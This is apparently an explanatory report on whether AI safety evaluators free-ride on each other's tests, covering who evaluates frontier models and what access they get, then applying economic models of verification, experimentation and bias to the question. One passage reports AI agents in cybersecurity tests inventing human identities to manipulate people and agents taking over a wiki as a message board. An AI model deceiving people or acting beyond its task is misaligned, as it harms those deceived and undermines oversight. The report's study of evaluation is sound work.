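# Free-riding on shared safety evaluations across AI labs and evaluators

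## What do AI labs and evaluators share, and what would free-riding on it mean?

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems to learn how they could cause harm. A test might check whether a model gives real help to someone planning a biological attack, or whether it deceives the people it works for. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before a release and report them in a document called a system card. Private organisations and government institutes test many of the same models. In this report, "evaluator" refers to any of these groups, including the developers' own teams.

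Evaluators look for failure modes, which are distinct ways a system can behave harmfully or unreliably. They use test suites, which are fixed collections of tasks or prompts, with scoring rules, that work on many models. They also use red teams, which are groups that try to make a system fail and adapt their search as they go. Both are expensive, so evaluators run one another's suites and read one another's results.

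Borrowing an evaluation avoids paying for it twice, but it may also lead somebody to stop looking for dangers. If every evaluator assumes that another has checked for a given failure mode, nobody checks for it, and the result is an unrun investigation. Evaluator bias is a different and more familiar problem. It is a systematic tilt in what an evaluator reports, for example towards good news for a paying client. Unlike an unrun investigation, it leaves a report that sceptics can criticise.

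### Who tests, and who pays

A developer's own team has the most computing power and the fullest view of the model. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the usual procedure. The team first tests whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to help substantially with weapons development. If it has, the team adds safeguards and tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company pays for all of this and decides how to act on the results.

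Private evaluators are tiny by comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the whole outside workforce, including government institutes, is probably a few hundred full-time people. It counts roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception. SecureBio covers biological risks, and Transluce, another non-profit, focuses on examining models' internal workings.

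Evaluators get their money from philanthropy and from the companies they test. METR is funded by donations, including support from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model time from them. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or in credits for using its models. Some decline it, and no payment depends on the results.

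Critics doubt that such rules create much independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced donors and careers across the field and found that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. His concern is bias and public trust, but the same ties could also affect which investigations never get run, since people with the same funders and former colleagues may share a view of which dangers are worth investigating. This is an inference that his chart of connections does not test.

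Governments pay for their own safety institutes. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has far fewer resources. Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. Several other countries have institutes, and some institutes test models jointly.

### What each of them can see

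Brundage and colleagues sort access into levels. Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading the outputs, as any customer can. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers). White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training data, source code and internal documents form a separate category, "outside-the-box".

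At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had little more than black-box access to models. They rarely had more than a few weeks for an assessment, and often only days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, they also often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. That is too late to catch problems that arise while a company is still training a model or using it in-house.

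This began to change in the autumn of 2026, after companies pledged in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and that Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within preset categories, and it decides which material falls into them.

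OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, on narrower terms, with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses model internals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce gets six weeks and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, also criticised the limited access, saying that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages.

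### What they share

Test suites are the easiest resource to share. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI lists among the outside evaluations that supplemented its own tests of GPT-5. The list also includes METR's time-horizon measurement, which estimates the length of tasks an AI agent can finish. Software can be shared in much the same way, and Transluce builds open tools for analysing what agents have done.

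Results are another matter, because they can reach an evaluator before it has chosen what to test. With GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers an early version of the model together with some of its own evaluation results, to make concrete the improvements it was seeing. The testers knew part of the developer's answer before they had produced their own. (They may well have tested better for it. An evaluator who knows where a model has improved knows where to push.)

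Sharing a method can replace running the test again. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it by training it further to be dangerous and measuring the result. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review this work "rather than repeat similar work". They spent several weeks reviewing the procedure and the data, and their recommendations changed the final version.

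Reports of specific failures are perhaps the most valuable thing to share, because they show others what to look for. The UK institute published an incident report after agents in its cybersecurity tests invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) discusses that case alongside one in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for many months before the news came out, and during that time no other evaluator could use the discovery.

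### Why a finding resembles a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to keep others from using it, as with street lighting. A published safety finding is close to a public good. Once one party has paid to find a flaw, every developer with a similar model can check for it.

Suppose a search costs $1 million, and each of four developers would gain $400,000 from knowing the results. Together they would gain $1.6 million, so the search is worth running. But a developer that pays for it alone loses $600,000, and each would rather another went first. They can solve this by agreeing to split the bill.

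Now suppose the search costs $5 million and would spare people outside the four companies $10 million of harm. The search is still well worth running, but the four developers would turn it down even with a perfect agreement among themselves, because most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders bear the risks of AI systems they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. Developers decide how much to spend on their own tests and, for the most part, what others may examine. Donors and governments can act on outsiders' behalf by funding evaluators, but the developer still has to grant access.

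Safety evaluations are only partly like street lighting. A flaw in one company's model may not exist in another's, and a developer has a private reason to search for flaws in its own model because it can then fix them. Developers also have private reasons not to search. Brundage and colleagues note that public reports of incidents can bring bad press, which could tempt a company to obscure what it knows.

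Contracts also let companies withhold findings. OpenAI's standard terms require its written approval before an assessor publishes, and the Transluce agreement bars publication of results on internal-only models. Secrecy can be legitimate, since some findings would help an attacker. But an evaluator can free-ride on others' findings only if it expects them to be shared.

### Free-riding and its look-alikes

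An evaluator free-rides when it does less independent search than it otherwise would because it expects to benefit from someone else's. Independent search is the work of looking for failure modes with methods, assumptions or test cases not taken from another evaluator. Free-riding is hard to see from the outside because several innocent habits look the same.

Reusing a good test is often sensible. Brundage and colleagues observe that when evaluators use different scoring rules and threat models, comparing their results becomes difficult or meaningless. A common test suite fixes that. Whether reuse is free-riding depends on what evaluators do with the effort they save. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving red teams a list of known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste time rediscovering them. A red team free-rides if it uses the list to do less testing instead of widening the search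 to other vulnerabilities.

Evaluators can also end up running similar tests without paying attention to each other. If each gets ten days of black-box access, each will pick tests that fit those limits. Low query limits and a shortage of specialists narrow the choice further. Under those conditions, even evaluators working in isolation would probably converge somewhat. Hiding their results from one another would not change that, but longer and deeper access might.

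Evaluators also repeat tests to check earlier results. The Frontier Model Forum separates confirmation, which checks whether a developer's own tests were sound, from robustness assessment, in which outsiders apply methods they choose themselves. Rerunning a test can expose a scoring error or a result that reverses when a prompt is reworded. It isn't meant to find new kinds of failure and seldom does. Checking also takes time away from independent search, so a field could do a lot of testing and little exploring even if no one were free-riding.

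The gpt-oss review shows how hard real cases are to classify. It resembles free-riding because outsiders did not run the expensive experiments, which OpenAI had already run. OpenAI says few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and skill for such work. If that is right, the assessors did not skip any work they could have done. It would count as free-riding only if one of them could have run a smaller version and chose not to because OpenAI had already run its own.

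### The question, and what would answer it

Evaluators might find more distinct failure modes if they saw less of each other's work or were rewarded differently for their own. Either change should be judged by how many distinct failure modes all the evaluators find together, given the same money, staff and access. The number of tests is a misleading measure because ten evaluators can run ten thousand tests and find the same flaw. The two changes could also have opposite effects. Hiding results might stop evaluators from relying on each other but also lead them all to pursue the same easy discoveries, whereas a bonus for new failure modes might work best when everyone can see what is already known.

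Strong evidence of free-riding would come from an experiment that hid results from randomly chosen groups of evaluators, if those groups together found more failure modes than groups that saw the results. Records of an evaluator dropping a planned investigation because another had published on the subject would also help. Overlap alone in the tests that evaluators run is weak evidence, because every other explanation that could be mistaken for free-riding also predicts it.

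It would count against free-riding if evaluators who had never seen each other's work overlapped just as much, or if evaluators tended to move to new topics after someone else published. There is slight evidence of the second. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors choose projects partly for what they will learn, for instance whether an engagement lets them pioneer a new kind of access. This gives them a reason to seek novelty, but they can pioneer a new kind of access without looking for a new failure mode.

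Direct evidence from AI testing is thin, so much of the argument relies on economics, experiments with people and other inspected industries. OpenAI's pilots with embedded evaluators may add some evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for METR, which let METR set its own priorities within one large training run and look for failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will publish which of its requests for access OpenAI declined. If evaluators with more freedom start to test different things, narrow access was probably what had kept them testing the same things. But evaluators in these pilots also see far more of OpenAI's own test results than before, so any change in how they search will have at least two possible causes.

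## When does sharing results reduce the amount of testing done?

Sharing results can tempt evaluators to free-ride, but it also gives them information they would never have found alone. Economic models show when each effect is larger. These models concern buyers, drug trials and oil exploration, so they can show how free-riding among AI evaluators would work but not how much of it there is.

### Two parties and one question

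*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) models an organisation that wants an audience to accept something. The organisation publishes some evidence, and each member of the audience can then pay to learn the truth before deciding. In AI, the organisation could be a developer that says its new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and the audience could be several other parties who can check the claim before relying on it.

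Each party knows its own cost of checking, and checks if the cost is below what it expects to gain. Costs differ, so an onlooker can only give a probability that a party checks. Call this probability *a* when nobody shares anything. Now suppose that each finding reaches all the other parties with probability *r* (the paper uses the Greek letter ρ). The parties choose at the same moment, so none can wait for another's answer. Each then checks with probability *p*, where

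*p* = *a*(1 − *rp*)^(*n* − 1)

and *n* is the number of parties. The product *rp* is the chance that one particular other party checks and its finding gets through. So 1 − *rp* is the chance that this party supplies nothing, and raising it to the power *n* − 1 gives the chance that none of the others supplies anything. Only in that case is a check of one's own worth having. The expected gain from checking shrinks by that factor. Because the model spreads costs evenly between zero and some maximum, the probability of checking shrinks in the same proportion. The unknown *p* stands on both sides because each party's choice depends on what it expects of the others, and only one value of *p* solves the equation.

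With two parties the power is 1, so *p* = *a* − *arp*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *ra*) = *a*, so *p* = *a*/(1 + *ra*). Under full sharing *r* is 1, and a party stays ignorant only if neither party checks. The table shows the results for two values of *a*. The last row is calculated from the model's formula.

| | *a* = 0.8, no sharing | *a* = 0.8, full sharing | *a* = 0.3, no sharing | *a* = 0.3, full sharing |
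|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each party checks | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Chance that a given party learns the truth | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that nobody checks | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Sharing makes each party less likely to know the truth when both would probably have checked anyway, but more likely when checks were rare to begin with. The switch comes at *a* = 0.618, where sharing doesn't change either party's chance of knowing the truth.

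But the chance that nobody checks goes up in both cases. This is true for any number of parties, because *p* is smaller than *a* whenever there is some sharing. At *a* = 0.3, each party is better informed than before, because without sharing it often didn't learn what the other had found. But it is also more likely that nobody runs the investigation. Someone who asked the parties what they knew would conclude that sharing had worked.

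Even a little sharing can cause much of the harm. When *a* = 0.8, a 25% chance that findings spread lowers each party's chance of learning the truth from 0.80 to 0.72.

Larger groups spread knowledge better. With ten parties, *a* = 0.3 and full sharing, the formula gives each party a 0.68 chance of learning the truth, up from 0.30 without sharing. But the expected number of checks falls from 3 to about 1.1, and the chance that nobody checks rises from 0.03 to 0.32. With a hundred parties and full sharing, the chance that nobody checks is about 0.08. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that as the audience grows without limit, everyone becomes almost certain to learn the truth, provided that each finding has a fixed chance of reaching the whole audience. They warn that the result could change if each party had only a few contacts, or if checking always cost some minimum amount. Few organisations can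 test a frontier model for any one specialised danger, so the small-group numbers are probably the better guide for AI.

### Why the parties gain and outsiders may not

In the model, sharing makes the parties better off on average even when it leaves them worse informed, because they save on checking. Suppose that acting without knowing the truth costs a party an expected $400,000, and that a check is equally likely to cost anything from zero to $500,000. Without sharing, a party checks whenever a check costs less than $400,000, which happens 80% of the time. With full sharing between two parties, there is a 56% chance that the other party learns nothing. Not checking therefore has an expected cost of only $222,000, so a party whose check would cost $300,000 stops checking and is better off.

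Averaged over all possible costs, each party saves about $110,000 on checks and loses about $43,000 more to mistakes, for a net gain of about $67,000.

That sum leaves out harm to people outside the two organisations, which an uninformed decision could cause by, for example, releasing an AI model with an undiscovered flaw. Sharing has raised the chance of an uninformed decision from 20% to 31%. If each such decision costs outsiders more than about $620,000, their losses outweigh what the parties save. This threshold is only about one and a half times a party's own stake, which is low for a failure that could injure the public.

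At *a* = 0.3 the outsiders' position depends on what protects them. If each developer has to know about a flaw in order to fix it, then outsiders gain from sharing, because more developers know. But suppose that every evaluator reports in confidence to a government that can stop a release. One finding is then enough, and the chance that nobody checks is what matters. Evaluators who can't see each other's results do better on that measure at both values of *a*. (This works only if the evaluators don't also come to rely on the government's warning, since that would be sharing by another route.)

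Lukyanov and Safaryan find conditions under which wider sharing leads the organisation that publishes the original evidence to publish more, while cheaper checks lead it to publish less and leave the checking to its audience. Cheaper checks can then leave everyone worse informed, because the extra checks don't always make up for the evidence no longer published. So if free model access made outside testing cheaper, a developer might shorten its system card. The result depends on how much publishing costs the organisation and how sceptical its audience is, and nobody has measured either for AI developers.

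### When parties can watch and wait

Real evaluators can test for a month, look at what others have found, and then decide whether to continue. Economists call this strategic experimentation and study it with the "two-armed bandit", a model based on a slot machine with two levers. One lever has a known payoff. The other is risky and might be better or worse, and the only way to find out is to pull it.

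Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the problem from one player to many who face the same choice and learn from each other's pulls. They found two opposing effects. Players free-ride on each other's pulls, but a player may also pull more now because good news would lead the others to pull later, and the first player would learn from those pulls. They call the second effect the encouragement effect.

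In the version in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005), a good risky lever pays out at random times and a bad one never does. A single payout therefore proves that the lever is good, and until then each pull without one makes everyone more pessimistic. The paper's examples are health authorities trying a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site. A new area of AI safety testing is similar because it may contain serious failures or none, and after months without finding any, there seem to be none.

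Keller and colleagues calculate how pessimistic a group of *N* players should become before it gives up, if the players cooperate. They should stop when the probability that the lever is good falls to

*μs* / [(*μ* + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*]

Here *s* is the payoff rate of the safe lever, *g* is the average payoff rate of a good risky lever, and *μ* is the players' impatience relative to how fast a good lever pays out. If *s* = 1, *g* = 2 and *μ* = 1, a player alone stops testing the risky lever when the probability that it is good falls to 1/3. Four cooperating players should keep going until it falls to 1/6, because a discovery is worth four times as much to the group.

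Four self-interested players who all behave alike stop searching when they put the chance that the lever is good at 1/3. Keller and colleagues prove that the total amount of searching is the same as for one player, however many players there are. If the four start out thinking the lever is as likely good as bad, and it is in fact good, they give up before finding out half the time, compared with one time in five for cooperating players. Self-interested players are also slow, because each searches less as doubt grows and leaves more of the work to the others.

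Keller and colleagues find that taking turns helps. Players learn faster when they share the burden more evenly, and a group whose members swap roles in ever smaller steps can come close to the ideal amount of search, though not at the ideal speed.

This version is an extreme case with no encouragement effect, because a single success settles the question for everyone and the pioneer learns nothing from others' later pulls. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) let the risky lever pay out at either a high or a low rate, so players must judge it by how often it pays. The encouragement effect then appears in every equilibrium they study. AI evaluators seldom settle a question with one result, so they may keep searching longer than the extreme case implies.

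Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) prove in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* that two players who see each other's choices but not each other's results never search less than they would if results were public. If one player keeps pulling the risky lever, the other can't tell whether it has found something or is just persistent, and so becomes more hopeful. This also gives the first player a reason to continue after a failure, to encourage the other to search too.

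The secrecy can lead to too much searching. Renault and colleagues show that, in equilibria where neither player randomises and beliefs about unexpected moves are reasonable, the two players make between roughly the ideal number of attempts on an empty lever and twice that number. The AI equivalent would be a public list of topics under investigation, with the results held back for a while. This might keep evaluators searching longer, but they would waste some time on areas where a colleague already knew there was nothing to find. Delay also has a drawback that the model leaves out, since developers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about.

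### Who is connected to whom

An evaluator may be in close touch with two developers and know little about the rest, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that everyone can see everyone else. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) studies people who can use whatever their direct contacts produce. It shows that every network has an equilibrium in which some members contribute and others free-ride, and that in many networks this is the only kind of equilibrium.

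Suppose ten organisations each share results only with an eleventh, central organisation, and each of the eleven is content once it or a contact has searched. The central organisation might do the only search while the other ten rely on it, or the ten might each search while the central one does not. Both arrangements are stable, but the second produces ten times as much searching as the first.

Concentrating the work in a few organisations can help. Bramoullé and Kranton find that society can gain when the contributors have links to many others, and specialists such as SecureBio may well search for biological dangers better than ten generalists would. But Bramoullé and Kranton's model leaves out specialists' blind spots. If everyone relies on one organisation for biology, they all miss whatever dangers it fails to think of.

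A new link gives people access to more of what others produce but weakens their incentive to produce it themselves, so a network with some links missing can do better overall than a fully connected one. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) models this over time, for agents who see their contacts' successes but not their efforts. When every agent is linked to every other, the whole group searches only as much as one agent would alone. Agents in a line, each linked only to its neighbours, eventually learn the truth, but slowly. In large networks, total information falls as the number of links grows, while the agents' welfare is highest at an intermediate number of links, where there is enough searching and news still travels fast.

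As in Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, "welfare" here means that of the people searching. Outsiders might prefer a sparser network than the searchers would if they want rare dangers found, or a denser one if speed matters more to them. The theory can't predict which they would prefer without an estimate of how much harm a flaw does while news of it is still spreading.

### How a failed search can end all searching

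Sharing can also stop a search when everyone has honestly concluded that there's nothing left to find. The basic idea is the information cascade, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines as a situation in which people do best to ignore their own private information when they act.

In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private piece of evidence that is right more often than not. Ann follows hers. Bob sees Ann adopt and infers that her evidence was favourable. If his is favourable too, he adopts. If it isn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol knows that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Even if her own is unfavourable, it can't outweigh theirs, so she adopts regardless. The next person therefore learns nothing from her choice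 and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after, so a thousand people can end up agreeing based on only two people's evidence.

If people could see each other's evidence as well as their choices, this wouldn't happen, because the evidence would accumulate and the group would eventually choose correctly. Evaluators therefore have a reason to publish their data and methods along with their verdicts. In the models above, seeing others' findings leads people to search less, but that doesn't arise here because Ann, Bob and Carol get their evidence for free. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people copy one another more readily when they have to pay for their own evidence. In one field experiment they cite, professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' mistaken choices over their own information.

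Even when every result is shared, testing may stop too early if each tester stays only briefly. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, study a series of agents who see all earlier choices and results, make a few choices each, and leave. There is always some chance that the agents permanently abandon the better option after an unlucky start, because no single agent gains enough from trying it again. Outside evaluators who get a few days with a model are in a somewhat similar position.

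Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, add the possibility of a formal investigation. Several firms use machines of the same design and decide in turn whether to replace them. Each has a private hint about whether the design is faulty, and can pay for a test that sometimes proves a fault. A firm that proves a fault earns a bounty. Everyone sees who tested and what they found.

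In one of their cases, a test finds a real fault half the time and never raises a false alarm, and a firm's private hint is right four times in seven. Suppose the firms' shared estimate of the chance of a fault is 25%. The next firm gets a worrying hint, which raises its own estimate to 31%. At this bounty and cost, a test is worth running only above 27%, so the firm tests. It finds nothing, and the shared estimate drops to 18%. Another worrying hint would raise the following firm's estimate only to 23%, so no firm ever tests again, even though there is still an 18% chance of a fault.

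Firms can stop testing too soon even when none of them is lazy or biased. Each reads the record correctly and makes a sensible choice for itself, but the consequences fall on later firms and on anyone a faulty machine might hurt.

Access to tests can still reduce firms' errors overall. Cheredina and Lukyanov work through another case in which firms start at even odds and hints are right three times in four. When the fault is real, access to tests raises the chance that firms wrongly settle on "no fault" from about 8% to 14%. When there is no fault, it cuts the chance that they wrongly settle on "fault" from 31% to zero. If the two situations are equally likely, the overall error falls from 19% to 7%. This lower overall error is less reassuring for a safety evaluator, because a missed danger is usually much worse than a false alarm. Larger bounties don't reliably solve the problem, since in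 some cases they raise both the chance of proof and the chance of a wrong "no fault".

### How well the models fit AI testing

In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, a check always reveals the truth, so a second check is worthless once you know the result of the first. AI tests, however, can miss problems. If an AI system has a 20% chance of containing some failure mode, and a test would catch it half the time, the chance is still 11% after one clean result. A second test with independent errors is a little over half as likely to find the problem as the first was, so an evaluator has more reason to run it than in the model. But if rerunning the same test suite misses the same cases each time, the second run adds nothing, and an evaluator with no other test available might as well free-ride.

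The models also assume a single yes-or-no question, so a party that doesn't check it has nothing else to investigate. An AI evaluator has hundreds of possible questions and can spend the effort it saves on another one. None of the formulas above accounts for this, which is the best reason to doubt that they apply to AI evaluation. They apply most directly where evaluators can't easily switch questions, either because only a few specialists can test for a given danger or because the saved money goes back to the developer.

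The chance that nobody checks also depends on timing. If two parties choose at the same time, each may stay idle in the hope that the other is checking. Suppose instead that one goes first and the second can see whether it checked. If the first did not check, the second checks with probability *a*. The first expects this and checks with probability *a*(1 − *a*). At *a* = 0.8 and full sharing, the chance that nobody checks is 0.17, compared with 0.31 when they choose at the same time. This small extension of the model assumes that the first party can wait for the second's answer before it acts. The improvement comes entirely from the second party knowing that the first has not checked. AI evaluators often lack that knowledge, because an evaluator that publishes nothing about a danger may have found nothing, never looked, or signed a contract that bars it from publishing.

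Lukyanov and Safaryan also assume that sharing is automatic, so a party can't hide a finding. Their model therefore leaves out evaluators with a motive to hide bad news, which economists study in separate models of biased experts. It also leaves out parties who misjudge how much sharing happens. Parties decide how often to check based on the sharing they expect, so they learn less than they planned to if less sharing happens. Suppose that two parties with *a* = 0.8 both expect full sharing and check less often, but contracts and redactions block every finding. Each then learns the truth with probability 0.44, compared with 0.69 if the findings had been shared and 0.80 if both parties had correctly expected no sharing.

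## Is a biased evaluator easier to correct for than a test nobody ran?

A test that nobody ran is usually a worse problem than a biased evaluator. Readers can correct for an evaluator's bias towards good news if they know how large it is, but they can't learn anything from a test that never happened.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI model has a certain failure mode. A neutral tester catches it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the failure mode. The tester catches it in 180 and misses it in 20, so 820 models get a clean report. The chance that a model with a clean report has the failure mode is therefore 20 in 820, or 2.4%.

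Suppose the tester is just as skilled but hides half of what it finds. It reports 90 failures instead of 180. That leaves 910 clean reports, 110 of them on flawed models, so a model with a clean report has a 12% chance of being flawed. A reader who knows about the hiding can calculate this chance correctly.

If nobody tests, the chance stays at 20% because there is no report to reweight. A reader who knows that nobody tested is uninformed but not mistaken. But a reader might take the silence for a clean report and believe the chance is 2.4%, which is an eightfold error. Taking the biased tester's report at face value produces a fivefold error.

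Correcting for bias makes the reader's belief accurate, but it doesn't recover the findings the tester hid. If testers each hide half of their bad findings, it would take four clean reports to push the chance below 2.4%, assuming each tester decided independently what to hide. If they all hid the same findings because the same client asked them to, the extra reports would add much less.

The general rule is that a clean report multiplies the odds of a failure by

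1 − *d*(1 − *h*)

where *d* is the share of failures that the tester catches and *h* is the share of those that it hides. The multiplier is 0.1 for the neutral tester and 0.55 for the one that hides half. For a tester that hides everything it is 1, so that tester's clean report is worth exactly as much as no test.

The same rule applies when a reader doesn't know whether anyone has tested. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a neutral tester has looked, and that it would have announced any failure it found. Silence then leaves a 12% chance of the failure, just as a clean report from the half-hiding tester does. The two problems can therefore leave a reader equally uncertain, but they need different remedies. An inspector or a whistleblower could reveal a hidden finding, because it still exists in log files and in the memory of whoever made it, whereas if nobody ran the test, someone still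 has to run it.

### Which gaps can reweighting fill?

Inverse-probability weighting is a standard way to correct a skewed sample. If a type of case had a one-in-five chance of being sampled, each sampled case of that type counts as five.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests and publishes 80% of its passes but only 20% of its failures. Readers see 720 passes and 20 failures, an apparent failure rate of 2.7%. Dividing 720 by 0.8 gives 900 passes, and dividing 20 by 0.2 gives 100 failures, so the true failure rate is 10%.

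Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, applies this method to people who choose one after another, each seeing a selective record of earlier choices. Shoppers, for example, see other people's purchases more often than their decisions not to buy. If people know how the selection works, and their private evidence is sometimes strong enough, they eventually choose correctly despite the skew.

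The method becomes less precise as the chance of publication falls. The variance of the estimated share is

*p*(1 − *q*) / (*nq*)

where *p* is the true share, *q* is the chance that a case of this type appears and *n* is the total number of cases. In the example, *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.2 and *n* is 1,000, so the estimate of 10% has a standard error of two percentage points. If the company published only 2% of its failures, the standard error would be seven points, and the estimate would be nearly useless. If it published none, the formula would require dividing by zero.

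Zhao shows that people can correct for even this, as long as only one type of case never appears. Suppose the company publishes no failures, but readers know that it ran 1,000 tests and publishes 80% of its passes. They see 720 passes, work out that there were 900, and conclude that the other 100 tests failed, a failure rate of 10%.

Readers can no longer count the failures when a company publishes neither its failures nor its cancellations. Suppose it planned 1,000 tests and publishes only the 900 passes. Readers can work out that the other 100 didn't pass, but those could be failures, cancellations or any mixture. A public list of the tests the company began would let readers tell them apart. But a failure mode that nobody thought of was never among the planned tests, so no list of tests would reveal it. Estimating how many such failures remain requires other methods, which have their own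 assumptions.

### When nobody knows the size of the bias

The calculations above depend on how much the tester hides, which readers rarely know. If the tester assumed to hide half its findings could be hiding anywhere from none to all of them, its clean report leaves a chance of failure between 2.4% and 20%, and 20% was the reader's estimate before the test. Bias of unknown size can therefore make a test uninformative, but it can't leave a careful reader worse informed than no test would have.

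Collecting more clean reports from the same tester may not narrow the range, because a long run of them makes it more likely that the tester is hiding failures. Suppose a tester is equally likely to be honest or to hide every failure, and it gives clean reports on ten different models, each with a 20% chance of the failure. An honest tester would produce ten clean reports only about 14% of the time, while a dishonest one would always do so. The probability that the tester is dishonest is therefore 88%, and each model has about an 18% chance of the failure, compared with 12% for a model after a single clean report.

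Small errors in people's beliefs about the selection rule can also do lasting damage. Zhao proves that for any limit on the error, however small, there are cases in which people whose beliefs are off by less than that limit never stop making mistakes. In these cases, they believe that one kind of choice is always recorded when it is occasionally left out, so they treat a blank as proof that someone made the opposite choice. An AI evaluator would be in this position if it assumed that other evaluators always publish the failures they find. The proof shows only that the mistakes never stop, and they could still be rare.

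### When a biased test is worse than none

Readers don't always correct for a tester's bias, and some decisions can't wait until they do. Suppose a government takes test reports at face value and lets developers release any model with a clean one. With a neutral tester, 20 out of every 1,000 models are released with the failure. With the half-hiding tester, 110 are. If nobody tests, 200 are released with the failure if the government allows untested models out, and none are if it makes them wait.

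A biased test is worse than no test if the model can't be released without a report, and better if the model would have been released anyway. The second situation is more likely in AI at present, because developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model. Even a strict government can't hold a model back over a missing test unless somebody thought to require that test.

The other point in favour of an unrun test is that someone may be able to run it later. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can withdraw or repair the model when a late test finds a flaw. This helps only if testers still have access and the harm hasn't happened yet. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model indefinitely, but the developer can't recall the copies.

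Someone can also redo a biased test, but they have less reason to than if nobody had run it. Suppose a second evaluator will run a test only if it thinks the chance of a failure is above 10%. If it corrects for the bias in the half-hiding tester's report, it estimates a 12% chance and runs the test, but if it takes the report at face value, it estimates 2.4% and doesn't. Uncorrected bias can therefore stop other evaluators from running tests, because they free-ride on an unreliable report.

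### Can bias lead to more searching?

A biased person may also look for evidence that a neutral one wouldn't bother with. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models a decision maker who relies on an adviser to search for evidence. The two want the same thing but start with different beliefs about the facts. For example, a general and an adviser may both want to win a war but disagree about how strong the enemy is. The adviser can hide evidence but can't fake it.

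Suppose a decision maker and an adviser are estimating some quantity. The decision maker's first guess is 0 and the adviser's is 1. Both want the final decision to be as close as possible to the truth, with losses that grow as the square of the error. The evidence is about as reliable as their first guesses, so it moves each of them halfway from their guess to what the evidence indicates. If the first guesses have a variance of 1, finding evidence is worth 0.5 to an adviser who shares the decision maker's guess, because it halves that variance. An adviser who disagrees also expects the evidence to move the decision maker toward the adviser's view. This would halve the gap between them, from 1 to 0.5, and so cut the loss from their disagreement from 1 to 0.25. That reduction adds 0.75 to the value of the evidence, making it worth 1.25 to this adviser, or two and a half times as much.

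That calculation assumes that the adviser and the decision maker both see any evidence the adviser finds. If the adviser can hide evidence, it has another reason to search. When an adviser with known views reports no evidence, the decision maker suspects it is hiding some and leans against the adviser's view. The adviser can avoid this only by finding evidence it is willing to show.

The drawback is that the adviser hides some evidence. If the adviser's effort were fixed, the decision maker would do best with an adviser who shared its opinion. But effort isn't fixed, and Che and Kartik prove that some adviser with a different opinion is always better than one with the same opinion, because a slight disagreement leads to noticeably more searching and very little hiding. The benefit disappears if the adviser makes the decision itself, because then it has nobody to persuade.

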